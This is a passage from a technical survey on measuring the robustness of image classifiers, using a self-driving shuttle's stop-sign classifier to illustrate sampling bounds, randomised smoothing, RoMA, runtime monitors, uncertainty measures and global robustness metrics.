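The arithmetic is the same as for the shuttle's test approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the flip probability is below 1 in 1,000, the computer needs enough copies, *n*, that a flip probability of 0.001 would leave every label unchanged at most 5% of the time:

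0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The computer therefore needs 2,995 copies without a single flip. If it runs them one after another, at 2 milliseconds each, the check takes about 6 seconds. In that time, 180 new frames arrive and the shuttle travels 30 metres, which is the maximum distance at which its stop signs are legible. If one copy flips, the computer needs about 4,740 copies to support the same claim.

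The classifier can run only 16 times in one frame interval. If all 16 noisy copies of the input keep its label, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the flip probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or 17%. Small samples are better at detecting fragile labels than at confirming robust ones. Sixteen copies will include at least one flip 81% of the time if a tenth of all noisy copies flip, but only 15% of the time if one in a hundred does.

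Batching helps considerably, because the copies do not depend on each other and a graphics processor can run many of them through the network together. Finishing 2,995 copies within one frame would require an average of 11 microseconds per copy, which is 180 times faster than running them one at a time. If the shuttle's processor can handle a batch of 256 in 8 milliseconds, the twelve batches needed would take 96 milliseconds, or almost three frames, which would be acceptable for checking selected images.

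Memory can also limit how many copies the network processes at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so at four bytes each, 2,995 copies occupy 1.8 gigabytes before the network computes anything. Smaller batches use less memory but take longer. Even with batching, a very strict target is impractical for every frame. Showing that the flip probability is below one in a million takes about three million copies, or about 94 seconds at the same speed.

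Random samples normally say little about the worst case, but they can support a worst-case guarantee if the operator changes the classifier. Randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with one that outputs whichever label is most common under Gaussian noise. If that label has a probability of at least *p*, which is above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. In the two-number example, σ was 0.5 and 97.7% of the copies kept their label, which corresponds to two standard deviations. The formula gives a radius of 1, the same as the direct calculation. Mangal and Păsăreanu note that smoothing can be very expensive because it also needs many runs per image. And since the computer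 has to estimate *p* from a sample, the radius holds only with a stated confidence.

### RoMA and the shape of the tail

Counting flips uses only the labels, not how close each copy came to flipping. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy and Katz introduced for image classifiers in 2021, also uses the class scores. It draws copies uniformly from an L∞ ball around the input and records the second-highest class score for each. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, it applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises every score to a power chosen to make the scores as close to normal as possible. A normal curve fitted to the scores then gives the probability that another class overtakes the original one.

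Suppose the shuttle's classifier outputs "stop sign", and the score for "no stop sign" averages 0.20 over 1,000 noisy copies of the input, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The label flips when this score passes 0.5, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 1 in 11,000. Counting the flips among 1,000 copies could not establish a probability that low.

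The extra precision comes from an assumption about scores that rarely appear in the sample. Suppose one noisy copy in 2,000 forms a pattern that flips the label, while the rest behave as described. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 61% chance of including no such copy. If it includes none, the fitted curve will understate the flip probability by a factor of more than five, and a test of normality cannot detect the error because the sample has no data in that part of the curve.

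The assumption does not always hold, even where there is plenty of data. Levy and colleagues also applied RoMA to two language models that classify short texts as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of the sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors instead, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. A sample of 500 sentences still gave an average robustness of 94.44% for the better model, close to the 94.61% they got by trying every possible typing error on the full set of sentences. Because both figures are averages over many sentences, their agreement doesn't establish that the estimate for any single sentence is accurate.

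To measure RoMA's accuracy, the team compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into smaller pieces until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. On six small synthetic networks, RoMA's robustness figures differed from the exact ones by at most one percentage point. RoMA took between 444 and 487 seconds per network, while Exact Count took between 211 and 3,696 seconds and was faster on two networks.

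The team then ran RoMA and Exact Count on five networks from ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark for verifiers. These are small networks, with about 300 neurons each, for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. RoMA produced robustness figures of 97.21% to 99.18% in 616 to 915 seconds, while Exact Count had not finished any of the five after 24 hours. The team calls RoMA's results on these networks accurate, but the one-point error applies only to the synthetic networks, and nobody can tell how accurate the ACAS Xu results are without the exact values.

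An error of one percentage point would also be too large for most safety claims. The highest robustness figure for ACAS Xu implies a violation rate of 0.82%, which is smaller than the possible error. On the synthetic networks, where between 11% and 95% of inputs violated the requirement, RoMA overstated robustness in four of six cases. The comparison included no network with a violation rate near 1 in 1,000, where the fitted tail matters most.

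These running times are too long to check every frame, since more than 18,000 frames would arrive during the fastest ACAS Xu run. RoMA's steps could run on a few hundred batched copies instead, but Levy and colleagues did not measure how accurate that would be.

### Watching the network's neurons

A few noisy copies of an input may reveal more if the computer examines the outputs of neurons inside the network. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, propose the neuron coverage change rate, which measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when random noise is added to the input. They expect larger changes for adversarial examples than for clean images because adversarial examples usually lie close to a boundary between classes.

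The average change alone did not separate attacked images from clean ones, because the most sensitive clean images changed more than the least sensitive attacked ones. The team therefore trained a small second network, with 1,792 parameters, to recognise attacks from the pattern of changes. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

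On one CIFAR-10 network, a detector trained on FGSM images scored 0.997 on FGSM and 0.999 on Carlini and Wagner's attack. It scored only 0.893 on JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels heavily, while an older detection method scored 0.989. Pu and colleagues attribute the lower score to their noise, which spreads small changes over the whole image. This weakness matters for the shuttle because a vandal's sticker resembles JSMA's changes more than faint noise.

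Unlike a proven radius, the score does not guarantee anything about a particular image, and the detector must be trained on examples of attacks. The experiments did not include an attacker who tries to keep the neuron changes small. The preprint describes the method as fast but lists measuring how much time it takes as remaining work.

### Comparing an image with earlier ones

Clemont, a tool by Gupta and colleagues, stores the inputs a classifier has received and their labels instead of using artificial copies. It raises an alarm when a new input closely resembles a stored one but receives a different label.

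The property it monitors is runtime input-output robustness. Let (*x*₁, *z*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *z*ₙ) be the inputs and outputs so far, with a distance *d*ₓ between inputs and a distance *d*𝓏 between outputs. The record is robust if, for every pair *i* and *j*,

*d*ₓ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ≤ ε implies *d*𝓏(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≤ δ

For class labels, the output distance can be 0 when the labels are equal and 1 when they differ, with δ set between 0 and 1. Any two inputs within ε of each other must then have the same label.

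Global robustness in this paper's sense requires the same implication to hold for every pair of possible inputs, whether or not they ever occur. A single violation on the road therefore disproves it, but a record without violations cannot prove it, because the record covers only the pairs that arrived. With ε = 1.5, the example classifier's record shows a violation if the shuttle meets both (2, 1) and (1.28, 0.04), which are 1.2 apart and have different labels. If the shuttle meets only points close to (2, 1), the record shows no violation, even though the same violating pair exists.

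A classifier that uses more than one label on a continuous range of inputs can never be globally robust in this sense, because two points on either side of a label boundary can be arbitrarily close. The disproof is therefore unsurprising. An alarm is useful because it identifies a specific pair of close inputs with different labels. If both images show the same stop sign, at least one label must be wrong, and the monitor has found an error without ground truth. If the sign is only just coming into view, both labels may be right. A person or another component has to decide which case applies.

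To find such pairs, the monitor has to search its stored images each time a new one arrives. The simplest way is to compare the new image with every stored one, which takes longer as the record grows. Clemont can also sort older images into an index, which speeds up the search, and keep recent images in a short list that it checks one by one. When the list is full, Clemont rebuilds the index to include those images. With the L∞ distance, the search can also be split among processors. Two images are within ε only if they are within ε at every pixel value, so each processor can compare one part of the images, and Clemont keeps only the stored images that match in every part.

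Gupta and colleagues ran attacked and ordinary images through a weaker and a stronger network for each of three image collections. The next table gives the share of violations and the search time per image with one type of index, a *k*-d tree. (The original table labels the violations as percentages, but values such as 0.948 make sense only as fractions, and they appear here as 94.8% and so on.)

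| Images | Numbers per image | Violations, weaker network | Violations, stronger network | Time, one thread | Time, 16 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 3,100 | 94.8% | 19.6% | 6.09 ms | 1.87 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | about 3,100 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.04 ms | 9.73 ms |
| ImageNet | about 150,500 | 76.7% | 18.6% | 37.73 s | 0.62 s |

The two CIFAR-100 networks are close together because even the weaker one came from research on adversarial training. The monitor's speed depends heavily on image size but not on the size of the classifier, which reached 366 million parameters in these tests. Searches on the small CIFAR images fit within a 33-millisecond frame, but an ImageNet search took about 19 frames even with 16 threads, and the index occupied 65 gigabytes. Comparing each image with every stored one was reportedly even faster on these test sets because the records were short.

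A shuttle's record would soon be longer. Eight hours at 30 frames a second produce 864,000 images, which would take up about 520 gigabytes at ImageNet size. The operator could discard old images, but the monitor would then miss any conflict with them.

The violation rates also depend on how the team built the test. The monitor could find an attacked image only because a close match, normally its clean original, was in the same record. On the road, the vandal's stickers are already on the sign when the shuttle arrives. Even if the camera recorded the clean sign the day before, differences in light and viewing angle will have changed some pixel by much more than 8/255, so the two images will not count as similar.

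For this reason Clemont can also measure how similar images are in content. A separate network turns each image into a list of 384 numbers, and images of similar things get similar lists. Storing these lists instead would shrink a day's record for the shuttle to about 1.3 gigabytes. But the results then depend on a second network, which can also make mistakes. For most kinds of damage in these tests, heavier damage led to fewer violations. Gupta and colleagues suspect that badly damaged images moved so far from their originals that the monitor no longer compared them. Heavy rain on the shuttle's lens could keep the monitor from reporting violations in the same way, just when wrong labels become more likely.

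## Do confidence scores and safety monitors measure robustness?

A classifier produces a softmax score with every label, without the extra time and memory needed to alter a live image or compare it with stored ones. Engineers often use this score to decide which labels to trust. It is the simplest form of uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how unsure a classifier is, or should be, about an individual prediction. Such estimates can help find wrong labels, but they don't measure how much an input could change before the classifier labels it differently.

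### What the usual scores measure

Softmax confidence is the score of the predicted class. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Neural networks often fall short of this. In their literature survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that softmax often yields overconfident predictions.

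The two-number classifier from the earlier sections shows that confidence can change while robustness stays the same. At (2, 1) its score is 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993, and the L2 radius is 1. Dividing the whole scoring formula by ten lowers the score to 0.5 and the confidence to 0.62. The score keeps the same sign at every point, so no label changes and the radius is still 1. Multiplying the formula by ten instead raises the confidence to almost 1, again without moving the boundary.

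In this classifier, inputs with higher confidence have a larger radius because the score changes at the same rate everywhere. In a neural network, the rate varies between inputs, so two images with the same score can have different radii. If both have a score of 5, but the score falls by up to 5 points per unit of distance around one image and by up to 50 around the other, their radii are about 1 and 0.1.

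An ensemble is a group of classifiers that engineers train on different samples of the same data and then run on the same input. The spread of their outputs shows how much the prediction depends on the accidents of training. The usual way to express it uses entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average output

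aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual outputs

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model, because inputs that look identical can belong to different classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from errors in the model itself, for instance because it had too few training examples or because conditions have changed. If two networks both give "stop sign" a score of 0.5, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is again 1 bit, but 0.92 of it is epistemic. (Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper substitute that runs a single network several times with randomly chosen units switched off.)

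Ensemble spread measures how much models disagree on one fixed input, so it can be small even where a small change to the input would change the label. Suppose an engineer trains ten versions of the two-number classifier, with weights that differ by about 1%. All ten classify (2, 1) as "stop sign" with almost the same confidence, and all ten switch to "no stop sign" when the input changes to (1.28, 0.04).

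An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data an input is. Some methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. Other methods compare the outputs of a network's hidden layers with those recorded during training. Neither kind of score locates the boundary between classes. If all the training inputs had coordinates between 0 and 3, the point (200, 100) would be very unfamiliar and (1, 0.51) would look ordinary, but their L2 radii are 199 and 0.008 respectively.

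### Widening the classifier's own distribution

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, calculate how wrong a classifier's probability model could be before a particular prediction changes, rather than estimating how wrong the model is. Their approach is based on earlier work on imprecise probabilities.

The method was designed for generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability *p*(*c*, *f*) for every combination of a class *c* and features *f*. Given the features of a new input, such a classifier outputs the class with the highest joint probability. Suppose a very crude version of the shuttle's classifier uses only the colour of the largest shape in the image, and has learned these probabilities:

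| Colour | Stop sign | No stop sign | Confidence in the label | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.300 | 0.050 | 86% | 0.200 |
| Faded pink | 0.009 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.008 |
| Other | 0.020 | 0.620 | 97% | 0.375 |

To get the last column, the calculation replaces the learned distribution *p* with a set of distributions around it. With epsilon-contamination, the set contains every mixture of the form

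(1 − ε)*p* + ε*q*

where *q* can be any distribution at all. At ε = 0 the set contains only *p*, and it grows as ε increases. The robustness of a prediction is the value of ε at which some distribution in the set no longer gives the original label a clear lead.

There is no need to try every *q*. The most damaging one puts all its probability on the rival class combined with the observed features. For a red shape, the two classes then tie when

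(1 − ε) × 0.300 = (1 − ε) × 0.050 + ε

In general, if Δ is the gap between the two highest joint probabilities, the tie occurs at

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

For red, Δ is 0.25 and ε is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

Counting images gives the same result. If the probabilities come from 1,000 training images, 300 show a red shape with a stop sign and 50 show a red shape without one. Adding 250 red images without a sign would produce a tie, and they would make up 20% of the enlarged collection. For faded pink, the original counts are nine and one, so eight more images would produce a tie. The classifier is more confident about pink than about red, but it has so few pink images that a change of less than 1% in the distribution could reverse the label.

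A high value supports the claim that, if the distribution of inputs in service lies within the set, the best possible classifier for that distribution would output the same label. That label can still be wrong, since even the best classifier mislabels some inputs. A change to the image can also change the prediction, even when the value is high. If mud turns the red shape brown, the classifier receives "other" instead of "red" and outputs "no stop sign".

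With many features, almost every exact combination of feature values has a tiny joint probability, so this global measure mostly reflects rarity. Detavernier and De Bock therefore also define a local measure for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. Such a classifier stores a small table of class frequencies and another for each feature in each class. The local measure contaminates each table separately by the same ε, and a short numerical search finds the ε at which the label changes.

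### Does it find wrong labels better?

Both kinds of measure can rank predictions from least to most trustworthy. To compare them, researchers reject the predictions one at a time in that order and record the accuracy of those that remain. The average height of the resulting accuracy-rejection curve summarises how well the measure ranks predictions. With four predictions, one of them wrong, a ranking that rejects the wrong one first gives accuracies of 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which average 94%, while a ranking that keeps it until last averages 48%.

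The original experiments used artificial data with three classes and four features. Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples, and simulated distribution shift by mixing a random distribution into the training distribution with a weight of up to 40%. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty measures became worse at ranking predictions. The two robustness measures stayed fairly steady and dropped considerably only in the most extreme case.

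Results on real data were less clear. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) tested naive Bayes on 14 public data sets, covering subjects such as credit approval and heart disease. Entropy had the higher curve on eight, and one of the two robustness measures did on the other six.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) added generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. They also repeated the naive Bayes tests with just 50 training examples and replaced each feature value in those examples with a wrong one 20% of the time. The table averages their published curve heights over the 14 data sets. The last column counts the data sets on which local robustness beat seven other measures.

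| Classifier and training data | Confidence | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Global robustness | Local robustness | Local robustness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, normal | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.887 | 6 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, few and corrupted examples | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.801 | 0.842 | 9 of 14 |
| Generative forest, normal | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.896 | 7 of 14 |

With normal training data, local robustness scored highest for naive Bayes more often than any other measure, but its average was slightly below that of plain confidence because it tended to win by small margins and lose by larger ones. On a set of heart scans, for example, it scored 0.892 and confidence scored 0.946. With scarce and corrupted training data, it had both the best average and the most first places, as the theory would suggest. However, the shift was artificial, and local robustness beat the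 ensemble by less than one percentage point.

In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) found that confidence was a poor guide to which of a generative forest's predictions were correct. They report accuracies at fixed rejection rates, averaged over 11 data sets. After they rejected the least confident 10% of a forest's predictions, 83.8% of the rest were correct. When they kept only the most confident 10%, accuracy fell to 81.4%, so the forests were wrong unusually often when they were most confident. Keeping the 10% ranked best by local robustness gave an accuracy between 90.2% and 90.5%, depending on how the calculation widened the distribution, and ranking by an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty gave 91.7%. They do not name a best measure, because the order changed with the classifier and the rejection rate.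 The robustness measures are more practical in one respect, because they work on a trained classifier, whereas the ensemble measures require training it again several times.

Since the two approaches capture different things, combining them could help. In the 14-data-set comparison, Detavernier and De Bock ranked the predictions by each measure and took a weighted average of the two ranks, with the weight tuned on the training set. They report that the combination wins in most cases, but many of those wins are ties with one of the measures, because the tuning often put all the weight on that measure. For naive Bayes, the combination was strictly better than both of its parts on eight data sets with global robustness and on four with local robustness. For the forests, it was strictly better on one data set with global robustness and on two with local robustness. The evidence that combining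 the measures helps is therefore reasonable for naive Bayes but weak for forests.

### What carries over to neural networks?

A typical neural-network classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns only the probability of each class given the input and has no joint distribution to contaminate. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, get around this by measuring the difference between two distributions through the odds they give to events. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, the robustness of the prediction becomes

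*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *p*₁

The shuttle's raw scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gave class scores of 0.82 and 0.18, so *r* is 0.78. Another distribution would have to change the odds by a factor of about 4.5 to alter the label.

With two classes, *p*₂ is 1 − *p*₁ and the formula reduces to 2 − 1/*p*₁. It then ranks predictions in the same order as confidence does, so it would add no information beyond the confidence of the shuttle's stop-sign classifier. With more classes, the rankings can differ. A prediction with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a robustness of 0.02. A prediction with 0.40 for the top class and 0.05 for each of twelve others has a robustness of 0.875, although its confidence is lower.

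For a softmax output, *p*₁/*p*₂ equals exp(*z*₁ − *z*₂), where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two highest raw scores. The measure therefore depends only on the gap between them, and multiplying all the raw scores by ten inflates both the measure and the confidence. Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first.

They tested the measure on 15 data sets with four kinds of tree-based model. In the examples they present, accuracy generally rose as they rejected the least robust predictions, and the measure did better than an older one designed for generative forests. They did not compare it with plain confidence in these rejection tests. They also used the measure to choose, for each input, between the two models with the best validation accuracy. One version of this method was more accurate than the single best model on 11 of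 the 15 data sets, though by less than 0.2 percentage points each time. After they corrupted 5% of the training and validation labels, it was more accurate on 12.

None of these five studies tested a neural network. The largest inputs in the tests of the discriminative measure had 40 features, compared with 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. Detavernier and De Bock consider image classification a promising next step because distribution shift is so common there, but they would first have to extend the local measure to more complex models. The results for naive Bayes and forests may not hold for the shuttle's camera.

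### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

A runtime monitor turns a score into a decision, usually by raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some monitors are part of the classifier. In learning with rejection, for instance, a network is trained both to classify inputs and to withhold doubtful answers. Ferreira and colleagues point out that any change to such a monitor requires retraining the whole model. A separate monitor can instead wrap a finished network, and a different team can develop it.

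Safety monitors differ in what they observe. A monitor that examines only the camera image is easy to build separately from the classifier, but it has no information about the classifier's particular weaknesses. The classifier's hidden layers contain more of that information, although researchers have not settled which layer to use. A second sensor can reveal some errors that the classifier's outputs do not. For example, a laser scanner could confirm that there is a flat object on a pole, but not that the object is a stop sign.

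Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that those are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The survey distinguishes this from looking for the wrong predictions themselves, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. A made-up winter day on the shuttle's route shows the difference. Of 1,000 images, 900 show familiar conditions, and the classifier mislabels 18 of them. The other 100 show snow, which was absent from training, and it mislabels 30 of those. A monitor that raises an alarm for every snowy image and no others is a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. As a detector of wrong labels it has these results:

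- It misses 18 of the 48 errors, or 37.5%.
- It raises false alarms on 70 of the 952 correct labels, or 7.4%.
- It withholds 100 labels, so coverage falls to 90%.
- It reduces the error rate among accepted labels from 4.8% to 2%.

All four figures matter, because a monitor can do well on any one of them while doing badly on the others. A monitor that rejects every image misses no errors but leaves no coverage. A useful baseline is a monitor that rejects 10% of images at random. It also reduces coverage to 90%, but on average it catches only a tenth of the errors and leaves the error rate at 4.8%.

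Published studies often report AUROC, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. An operator has to choose one threshold, so a more practical figure is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. When errors are rare, a high AUROC can also hide the fact that most alarms are false, as they were for the radius check on handwritten digits. According to the survey, a summary based on precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is better for such cases.

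In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three early monitors and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random one. One monitor observed the classifier's input, one its hidden layers and one its output. The 79 test collections covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, distribution shift and adversarial attacks. The researchers scored each alarm on whether the image was really unfamiliar and, separately, on whether the alarm blocked a wrong label. An alarm on a familiar image that the classifier had mislabelled therefore counted as a mistake on the first score and a success on the second.

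That benchmark is five years old, and researchers have proposed many detectors since. But the 2024 survey found conflicting results and no basis for firm conclusions about which ones work. Methods that adjust softmax scores had shown promise at detecting new classes, shifted images and attacks, but appeared to do worse at detecting the classifier's errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, and testing them against every threat that a safety analysis identifies. The shuttle's team would need separate results for snow, a scratched lens and stickered signs, and would also have to test ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

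## When is the whole model robust?

An operator needs a figure for the whole model's robustness to decide which of two classifiers to install, or whether either is good enough to release. A check on one live image is not enough for either decision. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that researchers have no agreed definition of this global robustness.

The strictest definition, which underlies Clemont, requires any two close inputs to have the same label. Close pairs that straddle a boundary always violate it. The survey describes a fix by Leino and colleagues, in which the classifier refuses to answer in a strip along each boundary. If the two-number classifier refused whenever its score lay between −2.5 and 2.5, the strip would be one unit wide, so any two inputs with different labels would be at least one unit apart.

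Even the repaired definition treats all possible inputs alike. Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like television static, and no camera on the route would produce them. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner warn in *VeriFlow* that a naive check of the entire input space also covers such unrealistic inputs. Most practical summaries therefore start from a collection of test images or a probability distribution over inputs.

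### Counting the inputs that pass

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change up to a fixed size ε:

RA(ε) = share of test images (*x*, *y*) with *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ of size up to ε

Some researchers leave out images that the network misclassified before any change was made, which raises the robust accuracy. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and 720 of those withstand every change, its robust accuracy is 72% when all images are counted and 80% when the misclassified ones are left out. The figure also depends on the method, since attacks tend to overestimate robust accuracy and incomplete verifiers tend to underestimate it.

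Which network looks better can depend on the choice of ε. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, compared networks that classify handwritten digits. At an L∞ limit of ε = 0.012, one network had a robust accuracy of 94.8% and another 93.9%. At ε = 0.04, the first fell to 40.4% and the second only to 71.9%.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how narrowly an image passes or how badly it fails. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) imagine a network for medical scans that withstands every change on 80% of images but often misreads the other 20% under random noise. If it misreads those half the time, it misreads 10% of noisy scans overall. Another network could misread only 5% of noisy scans and still have a robust accuracy far below 80%.

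An overall share can also hide a weak class. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the size of change needed to cause an error differed significantly between digits within the same network. They therefore define robust recall, which is robust accuracy calculated separately for each class. If 5% of the shuttle's test images contain a stop sign, robust accuracy can be 95% even if all of those images are fragile.

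### Averaging over corruptions

For accidental damage, engineers usually apply a fixed list of corruptions, such as blur or fog, at several levels of severity. Corruption error is the average error rate over the whole list. With *T* types and *S* levels:

corruption error = (1/*TS*) × the sum of the error rates over all types and levels

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) note in *TESTIFAI* that most corruption benchmarks use levels from 1 to 5. MNIST-C, a benchmark for handwritten digits, has fifteen types of corruption.

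Suppose the shuttle's classifier has error rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% at the five levels of rain, and 6% at every level of blur. Its corruption error is 6%, an average that gives every level the same weight regardless of the local weather. The relevant figure would be 1% on a route with only light rain and 15% during a storm.

It also usually leaves out combinations of corruptions. Arif and colleagues point out that a lane-detection network may cope with fog and with motion blur but fail when both are present. Multiplying the accuracies gives a quick estimate of the joint effect, so 90% under one corruption and 80% under another become 72% under both. This assumes that the corruptions act independently, and it counts the mistakes the network makes on clean images twice. A network with 95% accuracy on clean images would get an estimate of about 90% even if neither corruption affected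 it.

Testing every combination of corruptions soon takes a lot of computation. Three corruptions with six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three. TestifAI, the tool in the study, runs only the tests with one or two corruptions and trains a second model on the results to predict the rest. On four image tasks and one language task, it estimated average robustness under three or four corruptions with an error below 7%, while running the network 60% to 80% less often. These estimates could help a team find weak spots, but they are much too coarse to confirm a limit like the shuttle's one missed sign in 200.

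### Averaging over random changes

Total statistical robustness replaces the list of corruptions with two probability distributions. The assessor draws an input *x* from a distribution *D* of inputs, disturbs it at random, and averages the local probabilistic robustness PR(*x*) over all such inputs:

TSR = E[PR(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

Zhao defines this average in terms of stability. The original metric, by Wang, Webb and Rainforth, is instead an error rate measured against the true class, so stable wrong answers count as errors.

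The table compares four ways of training one network design on CIFAR-10. It shows the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. The noise is uniform, and its sizes are on the study's own scale, where 0.157 corresponds to about 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Noise up to 0.157 | Noise up to 0.5 | Attack up to 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
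| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| With noise up to 0.157 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
| With noise up to 0.5 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

Each version ranks first in exactly one column, so which model is most robust depends on the column. The noise results also weaken the PRBench study's argument that adversarial training leaves little need for separate methods against random noise. At both noise sizes, training with noise of the same size beat adversarial training by about four percentage points.

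Robustness to adversarial attack generalized worst to new images. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 67.3% of its training images but only 40.1% of the test images. For unaltered and noisy images, the gap between training and test accuracy was never more than nine percentage points.

Estimating the average over a test set takes far fewer noisy copies per image than certifying a single image. Showing that one image has a flip probability below 1 in 1,000 took 2,995 copies, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one copy of each test image was often enough to estimate the average, because the errors cancel out across images. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 89%, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points.

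But nobody can tell from the result where the failures are. A stability of 99% could mean that every image has a 1% chance of changing its label, or that 1% of images always change and the rest never do. With one copy per image, the two cases look the same. The second is probably closer to the truth, since Wang, Webb and Rainforth report that a small subset of fragile inputs typically dominates the average. On the shuttle's route, that subset could be one faded sign that the classifier misclassifies every morning.

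Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, compare pairs of inputs from the distribution instead of adding noise. Their property, now usually called probabilistic Lipschitzness, limits how fast the network's scores may change between similar inputs:

P(‖*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *k*‖*x* − *x*′‖, given ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − η

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from *D*, *s* gives the scores, *k* is the permitted rate of change, and η is the tolerated share of violations. To check the property, an algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, one for each input, and works backwards from the outputs to a region that contains every violating pair. It then draws pairs from that region and weights them by how likely they are under *D*, which is much quicker than sampling from *D* until rare violations appear. The 2019 paper includes no experiments.

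The property concerns scores, so it can hold even where labels change. The two-number classifier satisfies it with *k* = 5 and no violations, although (2, 1) and (1.28, 0.04) are only 1.2 apart and have different labels.

Requiring the two inputs to be close also gives rare conditions very little weight. Suppose a tenth of the shuttle's images show fog, and foggy images vary among themselves as much as clear ones do. In a random pair, both images show fog 1% of the time and both are clear 81% of the time. About one in 82 close pairs would therefore show fog, so the classifier could violate the limit on every foggy pair and still pass with η = 2%.

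### The spread of radii

Another approach is to measure the robustness radius, or critical epsilon, of many images and keep the whole distribution. The robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images with a radius of at least ε, with misclassified images counted as failures. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for 12 fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. They searched for each radius by running several proof attempts at once with different values of ε. A proof at one value also covers all smaller values, and an adversarial example at one value rules out robustness at all larger values, so the first result often makes the other runs unnecessary.

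For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a normal curve. Most adversarially trained networks did not fit this pattern. For many networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, exact proofs took too long to produce reliable distributions.

A buyer may still want one number. The mean radius, known as average minimum distortion, can look healthy when a minority of images have almost no margin. In 2025 Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, proposed reporting a low quantile instead. The robustness margin is the size ε_σ for which

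P(radius < ε_σ) = σ

With σ = 0.05, 95% of correctly classified images have at least this radius. They argue that engineers already know how to set a tolerable share of failures, whereas choosing ε requires expertise in verification.

The margin comes from a sample, so they report it with a confidence interval, calculated in two ways. The first method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the radii and uses the binomial distribution to choose two of them as limits. For 100 images and σ = 0.05, the second-smallest and eleventh-smallest radii enclose the true margin with about 95% confidence. The second method assumes a log-normal distribution and uses the mean and standard deviation of the radii's logarithms. If the median radius is 0.04 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimated margin is 0.04 × exp(−1.645 × 0.4), or about 0.021.

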